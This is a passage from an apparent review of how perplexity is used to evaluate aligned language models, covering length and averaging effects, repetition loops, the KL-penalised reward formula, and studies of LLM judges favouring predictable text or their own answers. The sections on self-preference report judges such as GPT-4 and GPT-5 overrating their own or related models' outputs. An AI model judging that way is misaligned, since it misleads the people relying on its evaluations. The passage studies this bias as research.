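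Early tokens are harder to predict because they have less text before them, so longer answers tend to have lower perplexity. If the first 10 tokens of an answer have a surprisal of 6 bits each and later ones have 2, a 20-token answer has a perplexity of 16 and a 100-token answer has one of 5.3. An alignment method that only lengthens answers could therefore appear to improve fluency. Self-perplexity has a similar problem. Yang, Li and Holtzman found that the branching factor usually falls as an answer goes on, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When they replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. Before comparing models whose answers differ in length, they cut the answers to the same length. The same control works for outside perplexity.

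Perplexity also depends on how a text longer than the scoring model's context window is split. Hugging Face scored one test set with GPT-2 Large, which has a window of 1,024 tokens. Cutting the text into separate blocks of that size gave a perplexity of 19.44, while overlapping the blocks so that nearly every token had at least 512 tokens of context gave 16.44. Chat answers seldom reach the window's limit, but capping their length also affects the score. Quamar and colleagues stopped most answers at 128 new tokens, so the score excludes any later problems, such as a loop of repeated phrases.

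Chat formatting also affects perplexity. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers around each turn, and a chat model may assign a lower probability to an answer without them. Counting the markers as part of the answer lowers perplexity, because a chat model predicts them almost perfectly. Adding five such tokens to a 20-token answer would lower its perplexity from 16 to about 9.2. A scoring model without chat training may assign the markers a low probability, so researchers should normally strip them before using one.

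Finally, the sampling temperature changes the generated text. Lowering it reduces self-perplexity, and usually outside perplexity too, but can hide differences between models. Yang, Li and Holtzman found a two-to-five-fold gap between starting and aligned models at a temperature of 1. On science questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 1.28 for its aligned version. Quamar and colleagues sampled at 0.9 with a penalty on repeated tokens, which would tend to raise perplexity. None of these settings affects held-out perplexity, because the model generates no text.

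### Averaging over many answers

There are two common ways to compute the single perplexity that a results table shows for hundreds of answers. *Lessons from the Trenches* defines perplexity by pooling, which means adding up the log-probabilities of all tokens in all the texts, dividing by the total number of tokens, and taking the exponential of the negated result. The other way, which Hugging Face's perplexity tool uses, is to compute a perplexity for each answer and take the ordinary average. In the tool's documentation, three texts with perplexities of 8.18, 33.42 and 27.01 have a mean of 22.87, whereas pooling would give 19.5 if the texts were equally long.

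The gap grows when perplexity varies more between answers. Two equally long answers with perplexities of 4 and 64 have an arithmetic mean of 34. Pooling averages their 2 and 6 bits per token to 4 bits, which is a perplexity of 16. A rival method whose two answers both have a perplexity of 20 wins under the arithmetic mean but loses under pooling.

Outliers make this difference matter in practice. Suppose 300 answers are equally long, and 299 have a perplexity of 10 while one, which is gibberish, has a perplexity of 5,000. The arithmetic mean is 26.6 and the pooled figure is 10.2. The mean draws attention to the broken answer, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the whole set is less fluent. Pooling matches the definition of cross-entropy, but it gives long answers more weight. If the answer with a perplexity of 4 had 300 tokens and the one with 64 had 100, the pooled figure would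 be 8.

Rounding can also affect comparisons between perplexities. Dong and colleagues report the same perplexity, 3.953, for three versions of their method that differ in the number of answers sampled per prompt. All the perplexities in their language-model tables are values that the 16-bit number format bfloat16 can represent, which are 1/64 apart between 2 and 4 and 1/32 apart between 4 and 8. The perplexities of the three versions may well differ slightly, and a gap of 0.03 between two others may be a single rounding step.

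### Which comparisons hold

Within one table, outside perplexities are comparable if every row uses the same scoring model, prompts, context, length cap and averaging. Sampling settings should match too, unless they are part of the method. Held-out perplexities are comparable between versions of one model on the same text. Dong and colleagues' LLaMA-7B figures meet that condition, but they can't be compared with the GPT-Neo figures, which are between 6.4 and 6.9, because GPT-Neo is a different model with its own tokenizer. Held-out perplexities for trained models are also not comparable with outside perplexities for best-of-N, even if a table lists them in the same column.

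Raw numbers from different papers are comparable only if the test text or prompts and all of these choices match, which is rare. It is safer to compare the direction of change, such as whether a method raised outside perplexity relative to its starting model. The size of the change is harder to compare, because the same change in style could shift perplexity more under one scoring model than under another. For the branching factor, Yang, Li and Holtzman compare each aligned model with its own starting model, which has the same tokenizer, and warn against treating ratios from different model families as precise comparisons.

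When a paper doesn't specify which perplexity it reports, readers can sometimes infer it from the results table. Dong and colleagues include rows for the dataset's preferred and rejected answers but leave their perplexity blank, because held-out perplexity needs a model to test and those rows have none. If they had used an outside model to score the text, they could have reported perplexity for both rows.

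## When likely text is good text and when it is not

Low perplexity is a useful sign of fluency when the risk is incoherent text, but not when the risk is dull or repetitive text. Alignment makes perplexity harder to interpret because a reward can push a model either toward or away from text that was likely under the starting model.

### Why broken text has a high perplexity

Language models learn mostly from text that is grammatical and stays on one subject for more than a few words. After "the dog chased the", a good model gives most of its probability to nouns and almost none to "of". A scrambled sentence contains many tokens as unlikely as that "of", so its perplexity is high, and a researcher can measure this without a reference answer. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), which discusses how to judge systems that transmit meaning, recommends perplexity as a supporting measure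 because it helps detect garbled text, but warns that a fluent sentence can have the wrong meaning.

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) shows three continuations of a complaint about a company's phone menu, with the total log-probability of each. The table converts these totals to perplexities, assuming each continuation is 30 tokens long, as in the paper's main experiment with OpenAI's GPT-2.

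| Continuation | Log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Strings such as "nightiopq HamidF daroyqg" | −229 | 2,070 |
| A sensible sentence about changing telephone numbers | −86 | 18 |
| Mostly a copy of the prompt | −23 | 2.2 |

The nonsense has more than 100 times the perplexity of the sensible sentence, so almost any threshold would catch it. The copy of the prompt has the lowest perplexity of the three, even though it is clearly not the best answer.

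### Loops get easier to predict

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that GPT-2 often repeats itself when it is used to search for the most probable text. The paper compared several ways of choosing tokens. Greedy search always takes the most probable next token, and beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones. Pure sampling draws tokens according to the model's probabilities. Nucleus sampling does the same after discarding the least likely tokens, here those outside the top 95% of the probability. GPT-2 then scored its own texts and human ones.

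| Source of the text | Perplexity | Share ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Pure sampling produced incoherent text, including "Bolivian Cavalleros" and the quotation "Lunch, marge". The perplexity of human writing falls between those of beam search and pure sampling, and nucleus sampling came closest to matching it.

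Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability GPT-2 gave to the next repetition, which kept loops going. This held for most phrases they tried, including random ones. They suggest that human text is less predictable because people avoid stating the obvious. In their view, a generation method should aim for a perplexity close to that of human text, so perplexity can be too low as well as too high.

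Perplexity falls when a model loops, whatever the cause, but researchers disagree about why models loop. Holtzman and colleagues blame the search for probable text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blame the training objective, which they say leaves too much probability on repeats and frequent words. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) reviews these and other explanations and notes that having so many makes it hard to establish the primary cause.

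Repeating the end of a text a few times makes the text worse but often lowers its perplexity. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 2,786 well-written texts from Wikipedia, scored with GPT-2 Large. Adding one copy of the last token raised the perplexity of 70% of the texts, as a fluency measure should. Adding three copies raised it for only 25%, and nine copies for 0.5%. Adding twelve copies of the last ten tokens lowered perplexity for every text, and the average dropped from 412 to 4.8. A few texts with very high perplexities inflate the first average, so the percentages are better evidence.

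In the same experiments, deleting the final punctuation mark raised average perplexity from 169 to 280, although few readers would mind its absence. Wang, Deng and colleagues collected no human ratings. They assumed that meaningless repetition makes a text worse, which is hard to dispute when the same phrase appears twelve times.

### Quality peaks at a middling probability

Zhang and colleagues chose 100 continuations across a wide range of probabilities and had crowdworkers rate each from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. At 30 tokens, this peak corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. They call the region of higher probability beyond the peak the likelihood trap.

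Less than 0.5% of the probability in GPT-2's own distribution lay in the trap, so ordinary sampling from such a model will seldom reach it. Outside the trap, more probable text was usually better. The trap matters when a method favours probable text more strongly than ordinary sampling does, as beam search does and an alignment method can.

In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for the peak. They measure a text's information content by its negative log-probability. They propose that text seems human when its information content is close to the entropy of natural language, because text with much more information is hard to process and text with much less is boring.

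To test this, they generated stories and news summaries with several decoding methods, including greedy search, beam search and nucleus sampling. Five people rated each of 200 texts per method and task, judging the stories for fluency and naturalness. For every prompt, they estimated the model's entropy from 100 ordinary samples. The human-written story and the three best-rated generated ones fell within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than ordinary samples did (significant at the 1% level). Stories inside that range had higher average ratings than stories outside it. The worst-rated stories tended to have too little information rather than too much, probably because several of the methods search for probable text.

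The pattern held when Meister and colleagues divided information content by length, which makes it the logarithm of perplexity. But the model that wrote the stories also scored them, and a different scoring model would put the peak somewhere else. The perplexity of human text on the same task gives a rough idea of where the peak would be. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), which rewrites AI text in a human style, GPT-2 gave the human versions a perplexity of 23.69. The outputs of two small BART models scored 26.69 and 27.15, and those of a tuned Mistral-7B scored 9.03. The paper treats the Mistral output as too smooth, although a "lower is better" ranking would put it far ahead of the human versions. The paper also says that a different register or sentence structure may explain part of the gap.

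### Perplexity against ratings in 2026

The most thorough recent test concerns diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Researchers usually compare these models by the perplexity of their samples under GPT-2 Large. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) tried to get a good score without a trained model. One of their programs repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency. Its output begins ", the. to of and a in" and scores 19.6. Ordinary web text scores 17.1, and the trained models range from 19.3 to 110.5.

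Such text can score so well because it repeats. GPT-2 assigns the word list low probability only until the list starts again. The samples are 1,024 tokens long, so the list appears about two and a half times. If GPT-2 predicted every token after the first pass perfectly, an overall perplexity of 19.6 would mean a perplexity of about 2,000 on the first pass alone.

A common safeguard is to report how varied the tokens within each sample are. This program passes easily, because 400 different tokens are more varied than normal prose. Franca and Tong also point out that perplexity rewards collapse across samples. A generator that always returns the scoring model's single most probable text gets the best possible score, better than even a perfect copy of the scoring model would get.

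Nine people compared short extracts from real text and from twelve trained models, which gave 300 usable comparisons. Across the twelve models, the published figures give a rank correlation of 0.66 between low perplexity and high human ratings. Nemotron, the language-model judge that Franca and Tong prefer, has a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings. Most of the disagreement between perplexity and human ratings comes from one model, CoBit-M, which has the lowest perplexity but ranks ninth with people. Its samples are also unusually similar to one another. Without CoBit-M, the correlation for perplexity rises to 0.89.

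Perplexity was therefore a reasonable guide among models that had not collapsed, although 300 comparisons are too few to rank them precisely. The judge, Nemotron, did better than perplexity on the artificial text, since it ranked the word-list program last.

Other tests used a language model to rate fluency. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measured perplexity while pushing diffusion models toward a chosen topic, sentiment or style. For three models, lower perplexity went with higher fluency ratings (rank correlations of −0.77 to −0.88). For a fourth, LLaDA, the correlation was +0.21, so higher perplexity went weakly with higher ratings. LLaDA's fluency ratings correlated at 0.93 with the share of distinct word pairs, which falls when text repeats itself. Repetition is probably why perplexity did not track fluency for this model.

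*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same model to compute perplexity and to rate texts on 11 qualities. Texts with lower perplexity received higher ratings on all 11, including originality and novelty. Unpredictable text should, if anything, be more novel, so the correlation between low perplexity and fluency may partly reflect a judge's general tendency to rate predictable text highly, rather than an ability to recognise good grammar.

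Fluent text can have high perplexity. Among the examples in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a 13-billion-parameter model assigned the lowest perplexities to a repetitive passage and a very simple one, and the highest to a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound.

### What a reward does to likely text

These studies mostly take the model as given and ask which of its texts are good. Alignment changes the model, and the KL-penalised objective allows an exact account of how. Fix a prompt, and write p(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y and q(y) for the aligned model's. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty:

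J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log[ q(y) / p(y) ].

Both sums run over all possible answers. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log[ q(y) / ( p(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ].

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it need not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns it into one:

q\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting q\* into the objective leaves

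J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q‖q\*).

The first term does not depend on q. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best aligned model is q\*, the solution that DPO starts from. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this derivation line by line, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier.

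Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and the aligned model is the posterior. Without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, an answer that the starting model would never give stays impossible however high its reward, and two answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other.

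A small example shows how this affects perplexity. Suppose a prompt has three possible one-token answers with starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and β is 1. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, then divides each product by the sum of the products, 2.15. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the multipliers are reversed and the sum is 5.35.

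| Model | Probabilities of the three answers | Average reward, before → after | Perplexity under the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | – | 2.5 |
| Aligned, rewards 0, 1, 2 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.50 → 1.06 | 4.0 |
| Aligned, rewards 2, 1, 0 | 0.83, 0.15, 0.02 | 1.50 → 1.81 | 1.9 |

Alignment raised the average reward in both cases, as intended. Perplexity rose when the reward favoured the unlikely answer and fell when it favoured the likely one, although no answer became more or less grammatical. A very small β exaggerates the effect because the model gives one answer almost every time, and perplexity approaches 10 where it rose and 1.67 where it fell.

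The general rule follows from differentiating the formula. As 1/β increases, the average log-probability under the starting model changes at a rate of

Cov( log p(y), r(y) ),

the covariance between log-probability and reward among the aligned model's answers. If better-rewarded answers tend to be the more likely ones, stronger alignment lowers perplexity under the starting model. If they tend to be less likely, it raises it.

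Real rewards could raise or lower perplexity. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite evidence that human preference data favours familiar text, which would lower it. They also measured the change at each stage of training. They had 7-billion-parameter models from two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories, and scored each family's stories with the other family's base model. Supervised fine-tuning made Zephyr's stories 24.9% less surprising per token, equivalent to a fall in perplexity from 8.2 to 4.9. OLMo-2's stories became 9.2% less surprising per token, equivalent to a fall in perplexity from 6.8 to 5.7.

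DPO, the stage that the formula describes, then raised both figures slightly, to about 5.0 and 5.9. Nearly all of the drop in outside perplexity therefore came from imitating example answers. Someone comparing only the first and last models would have attributed the whole change to preference training.

### A trade-off between probability and reward

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, use the same formula to argue that reward and probability pull against each other. Taking its logarithm gives

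log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.

Now draw N answers from the aligned model and average each term. Let H be the aligned model's entropy, which is the expected value of −log q(y). The proposition is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

| H − log Z + (average log p) + (average r)/β | < ε,

where ε is any chosen tolerance and δ shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For a given aligned model, H and log Z are constants. The average log-probability and the scaled average reward must therefore add up to nearly the same total in almost every large sample, so a sample with more of one has less of the other.

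The proof relies on typical sets. A sample of N answers is typical if its average value of −log q(y) lies within ε of H. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of drawing an atypical sample is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of −log q(y). Replacing log q(y) with the right-hand side of the formula then gives the proposition. The argument requires H and V to be finite, which Tan and colleagues prove for transformers, the design behind most current language models. They also show that, for these models, the chance of an atypical sample shrinks exponentially with N.

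The small example fits the rule. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the average log-probability is −1.39 and the average reward is 1.06, so their sum is about −0.32. Adding H − log Z, which is 0.32, gives zero.

But the proposition alone does not produce a visible trade-off between ordinary samples. As N grows, both averages settle at fixed values, so repeated samples cluster around a point instead of spreading along a line. The small remaining differences have the same correlation as the individual answers. A clear line appears only if something, such as a change in temperature, shifts the average log-probability. Tan and colleagues argue that such changes let a user choose a point on the trade-off.

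The first experiment used 1,000 artificial strings with made-up probabilities and rewards. It used 1,000 samples of 100,000 draws each, built to cover a wide range of average log-probabilities. Among the typical samples, average log-probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.92.

The second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with RLHF to be helpful. The model answered 1,000 prompts twice under each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Across 50,000 large collections resampled from these answers, average log-probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.93. Higher temperatures gave less probable answers with higher rewards. Averages over such large collections hardly vary within one combination, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between the 25 combinations.

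They repeated the test with a DPO model based on Mistral 7B and found −0.97. This is weaker support than it looks, because they computed the reward from the ratio of the aligned model's probability to the starting model's. A low probability under the starting model raises that ratio by construction.

### The opposite pattern in single answers

Among individual answers, the relation was reversed, and more probable answers tended to have higher rewards. The rank correlation between log-probability and reward was +0.43 for the artificial strings and +0.38 for the Llama 2 answers. A reversal between individual cases and group averages is called Simpson's paradox.

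Four invented answers show how reward can rise with log-probability across individual answers but fall with it across group averages. Suppose two answers sampled at a low temperature have log-probabilities of −50 and −150 and rewards of 2 and 0, and two sampled at a high temperature have log-probabilities of −60 and −160 and rewards of 2.2 and 0.2. At each temperature, the more probable answer has the higher reward, and the correlation across all four is strongly positive. But from the low temperature to the high one, the average log-probability falls from −100 to −110 while the average reward rises from 1.0 to 1.2.

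The negative correlation describes what happened when the researchers changed how they sampled from a finished model, while the positive one is closer to the covariance that determines the effect of stronger alignment. If the positive correlation also holds among answers sampled in the ordinary way, lowering β would make the Llama 2 model's answers more probable under its starting model.

### From total log-probability to reported perplexity

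The theorem concerns the total log-probability of whole answers under the starting model. Outside perplexity is an average per token under a different model.

Longer answers tend to have lower total log-probability but not necessarily higher perplexity, which is averaged over tokens. If every token has a log-probability of −2 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), a 50-token answer totals −100 and a 100-token answer totals −200, but both have a perplexity of 7.4. A reward model that scores longer answers higher could therefore produce a trade-off between reward and total log-probability while perplexity stays the same. Length may explain part of the Llama 2 result, since the correlation uses total log-probability.

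The reward formula contains the starting model's probabilities but doesn't constrain those of an outside model used to measure perplexity. If the outside model assigns high probability to the same answers as the starting model, and the answers are equally long, roughly the same trade-off should apply. A higher temperature could then raise both reward and perplexity under the outside model without any loss of fluency.

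The trade-off also applies to one aligned model at a time. Changing the reward, β or the alignment method changes H and log Z, and so changes the total that the two averages must add up to. In the example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, alignment raised the average reward and lowered perplexity, and the proposition still holds exactly. Tan and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with a table in which one method beats another on both scores, and with one in which the method with the higher reward has the worse perplexity.

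## Whether judges favour text they find predictable

When a paper reports a win-rate and a perplexity, the win-rate serves as a check on quality and the perplexity as a separate check on fluency. The two are less separate if the judge favours text because it is predictable, since a method could then improve both numbers just by making its answers more formulaic.

Suppose a new method and its baseline give equally good answers, but the new method has a perplexity of 8 and the baseline 10. If the judge's odds of choosing the new method equal the perplexity ratio, 10/8, the new method wins 55.6% of comparisons. If the odds equal the square of that ratio, it wins 61%. Either way, the new method would look both better and more fluent in the results table. People may also favour predictable text, so the judge's preference is a problem only if it is stronger than theirs.

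Most of the evidence comes from research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. A model's own answers are usually more predictable to it than answers from people or other models, so a judge that favours predictable text would appear to favour its own answers.

### GPT-4 as a judge of its own answers

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and the users' votes on them. Eight of the models that had written answers also served as judges, and each judged its pairs of answers in both orders.

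Their measure adapts "equal opportunity", a definition from research on fair classifiers. It compares how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer and when they prefer the other one:

bias = P(judge picks its own | people prefer its own) − P(judge picks the other | people prefer the other).

A score of 0 means no self-preference, and a negative score means the judge undervalues its own answers. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them (0.945). They preferred the other model's answer in 278, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118 of them (0.425). The difference, 0.520, was the highest score among the eight models. Two open models, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, came next, and three others had negative scores.

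In one example, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5-Turbo lists some, while GPT-4 first explains that it cannot see physical objects. The human voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues found that such disagreements were often about style rather than clear factual errors.

The same counts imply a much smaller effect on the win-rate. People preferred GPT-4's response in 87.6% of these comparisons, and GPT-4 preferred its own in 89.9%. The bias score is large because people preferred the other response in so few comparisons that GPT-4's mistakes make up a large share of them.

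Noise in the human votes can also produce a high score. If a perfect judge's own answer is better in 90% of pairs and voters pick the worse answer 10% of the time, the judge agrees with 98.8% of the votes for its own answer. Half of the votes for the other answer are mistakes, so the judge agrees with only 50% of those. Its bias score is 0.49, although it has no bias. A perfect judge whose answers are better in only 10% of pairs would score −0.49. Strong models should therefore tend to get positive scores and weak ones negative scores, which is roughly the observed pattern. GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the stronger models, scored fairly close to zero, so noise probably doesn't fully explain the scores.

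### The case for predictability

Wataoka and colleagues tested whether familiar wording explains the bias. They computed the perplexity of both answers in each pair under the judge, given the prompt. They then sorted the pairs into bins by the difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and people chose the first answer in each bin. Four of the six judges in this test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did.

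Wataoka and colleagues then split each judge's comparisons by whether the judge had written one of the answers. At a similar perplexity difference, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it, and that this leads to self-preference.

The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, so they could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model that scored 0.520. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to cover stronger judges, and these also favoured predictable answers more than people did. But the dataset has no human votes on answers by the Llama models, so the researchers could not compare how these models judged their own answers with how they judged others'.

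The open model oasst-pythia-12b fits the explanation badly. It favoured predictable text more than people did and assigned its own answers lower perplexity than other models' answers, yet its self-preference score was negative. The noise effect could account for that if its answers were usually worse. Some of the apparent preference for predictable text could also be length bias, because longer answers tend to have lower perplexity and the bins do not hold length fixed.

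### Better, familiar or recognised

A judge might choose its own answer because the answer is better, because the wording is familiar, or because the judge recognises the text as its own. One equation can hold all three explanations. For answers A and B,

log-odds of choosing A = a(q_A − q_B) + b(log PPL_B − log PPL_A) + c(o_A − o_B),

where q is quality, PPL is perplexity under the judge, and o is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. A judge that responds only to quality has b = c = 0. Familiarity makes b positive, and recognition makes c positive. The opening example, with 55.6% and 61%, corresponds to b = 1 and b = 2.

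Fitting this equation to existing votes is risky, because nobody measures q perfectly. If a judge's own answers are usually good and the human votes are noisy, b and c will partly reflect quality that the votes miss. A controlled experiment with deliberately chosen pairs can separate the explanations. The table shows which answer a judge would favour if each explanation were the only true one.

| Pair | Quality | Familiarity | Recognition |
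|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good answers by other models, one more predictable | Neither | The more predictable | Neither |
| The judge's own answer and another that is equally good and equally predictable | Neither | Neither | Its own |
| The judge's own answer and another that is better and equally predictable | The better | Neither | Its own |

The first row matters most for scoring with both win-rate and perplexity. A researcher could create such pairs of answers by rewording an answer until its perplexity changes, then asking people to confirm that the new version is no better or worse. For code, the researcher could check this with a test suite.

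*Beyond the Surface* (2025) comes close to this design. It subtracts gold judgments, which stand in for true quality, from the scores that judges give their own answers, then examines how style affects the remainder. According to the literature review in Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from wording. But rewriting makes an answer both less familiar to the judge and harder for it to recognise as its own, so this result doesn't show which of the two changes reduced the bias.

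### The uncertainty critique

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that uncertainty accounts for most measured self-preference. A judge that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one. It could then vote for its own wrong answer about half the time without favouring itself.

Their null comparison starts with a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a reference answer. They record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer, then replace that answer with another model's, also worse than the reference, and record the probability again. Only the amount by which the first probability exceeds the second counts as self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 62% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time, a self-preference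 of 19 points.

Across judges and tasks, the comparison removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. Individual reductions exceed 100% when a judge favours its own answers less than the substitutes. Capping each reduction at 100% lowers the average only to about 85%, so the conclusion does not depend on these cases.

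The published average reduction of 89.6% leaves out the four results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which are even more striking. GPT-4 chose its own inferior news summaries 49% of the time on one dataset and 47% on another. It chose other models' inferior summaries about 67% and 70% of the time, so if anything it undervalued its own. These results are based on 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which were inferior. The task differs from the one in the Chatbot Arena study, but the results are a reason not to treat 0.520 as a fixed property of GPT-4.

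Self-preference did survive in some larger models. Llama 3.3 70B kept an excess of 23 points on MMLU, for instance.

The critique does less to undermine the idea that judges favour predictable text. If a judge overrates any familiar answer, it will overrate both its own wrong answer and a substitute that it finds equally predictable. Subtracting one from the other then removes the effect of familiarity along with that of uncertainty. Roytburg and colleagues measured how uncertain the votes were but not how predictable the answers were, so their results cannot show how much of the 89.6% is due to familiarity.

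### Comparing answers of similar perplexity

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested perplexity directly. Their judges decided separately whether an answer met each criterion. A program can check every decision on LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, and IFEval, which tests instruction following. For HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, the reference was a majority vote of five models.

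Self-preference can be measured as the rate at which a judge wrongly passes criteria that its own answers fail, divided by the same rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures and 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of about 20. A strong model's errors may be harder to spot, which could explain part of this gap, but the ratio was still between 5 and 12 when GPT-5 was compared with one strong model at a time on tests that both had failed.

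Nine judges had downloadable weights, so the perplexity of the answers under each of them could also be computed. The table shows the ratio among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity under each judge. It also splits each judge's own answers by whether the judge identified them as its own when asked.

| Benchmark | Most predictable quarter (95% interval) | Identified as its own | Not identified |
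|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) | 1.16 | 1.09 |

If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratios in the first column should all be close to 1. The LiveCodeBench ratio is not, although its interval is wide. The HealthBench ratio is only 3% above 1, and the IFEval ratio does not exceed 1. A quarter of the answers is also a broad band, so a judge's own answers could cluster at its most predictable end and still be more familiar than the answers they are compared with. The other three quarters contain too few of the judges' own answers to help.

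The judges may have inferred authorship from quality, which would weaken the LiveCodeBench split's apparent evidence for recognition. A judge might be more likely to label a program as its own if it rates the program as correct. The programs it labels this way would then be the ones it overrates, even if it could not recognise its own code.

When a question is in English, judges tend to prefer an English answer to one in another language. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether this could be because models have seen more English text and are more familiar with it. For M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained for multilingual work, the correlation between the difference in log-perplexity and the strength of preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity would account for 9% to 16% of the variation in a simple linear model. At equal perplexity, the answer's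 language still affected the judge's preference, most clearly for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

These correlations may understate the link. To stop unfamiliar phrasing from inflating perplexity, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style, then scored only the words that carried the answer. They warn that errors in this procedure add noise, which tends to weaken a correlation. The answers also came from a multiple-choice exam, which leaves less room for style than a chatbot's reply. Without human preferences for comparison, a correlation of −0.4 cannot show whether the judge favours predictable text too much.

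### A taste shared between models

When GPT-4 compares answers from two small open models, it wrote neither of them, so self-preference in the strict sense does not affect the win-rate. A general bias towards text that is predictable to language models would still matter, because the same text might also be predictable to the model used to compute perplexity.

Żatuchin found signs that models have similar preferences in data from an earlier experiment. Five models, including GPT-4, chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same product, research paper or film. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. After allowing for how attractive each model's text was in general, the models favoured their own text by only 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin declares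 a competing interest, as he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the underlying data are public. The experiment did not measure perplexity, so the shared preference may have been for a promotional tone or some other feature rather than predictability.

Judges also seem to favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), no judge scored its own output, but judges still favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, according to Żatuchin's summary. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar bias with medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and favoured answers from its own family by about as much. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the paper describes the effect as an affinity for a kind of output rather than recognition.

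Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the prose from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated all the selections without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average. This difference vanished once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges whose scores varied too little. On every criterion, at least 81% of those two judges' ratings fell on two adjacent scores. Labelling a selection as the judge's own, instead of another model's, raised its rating by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made it.

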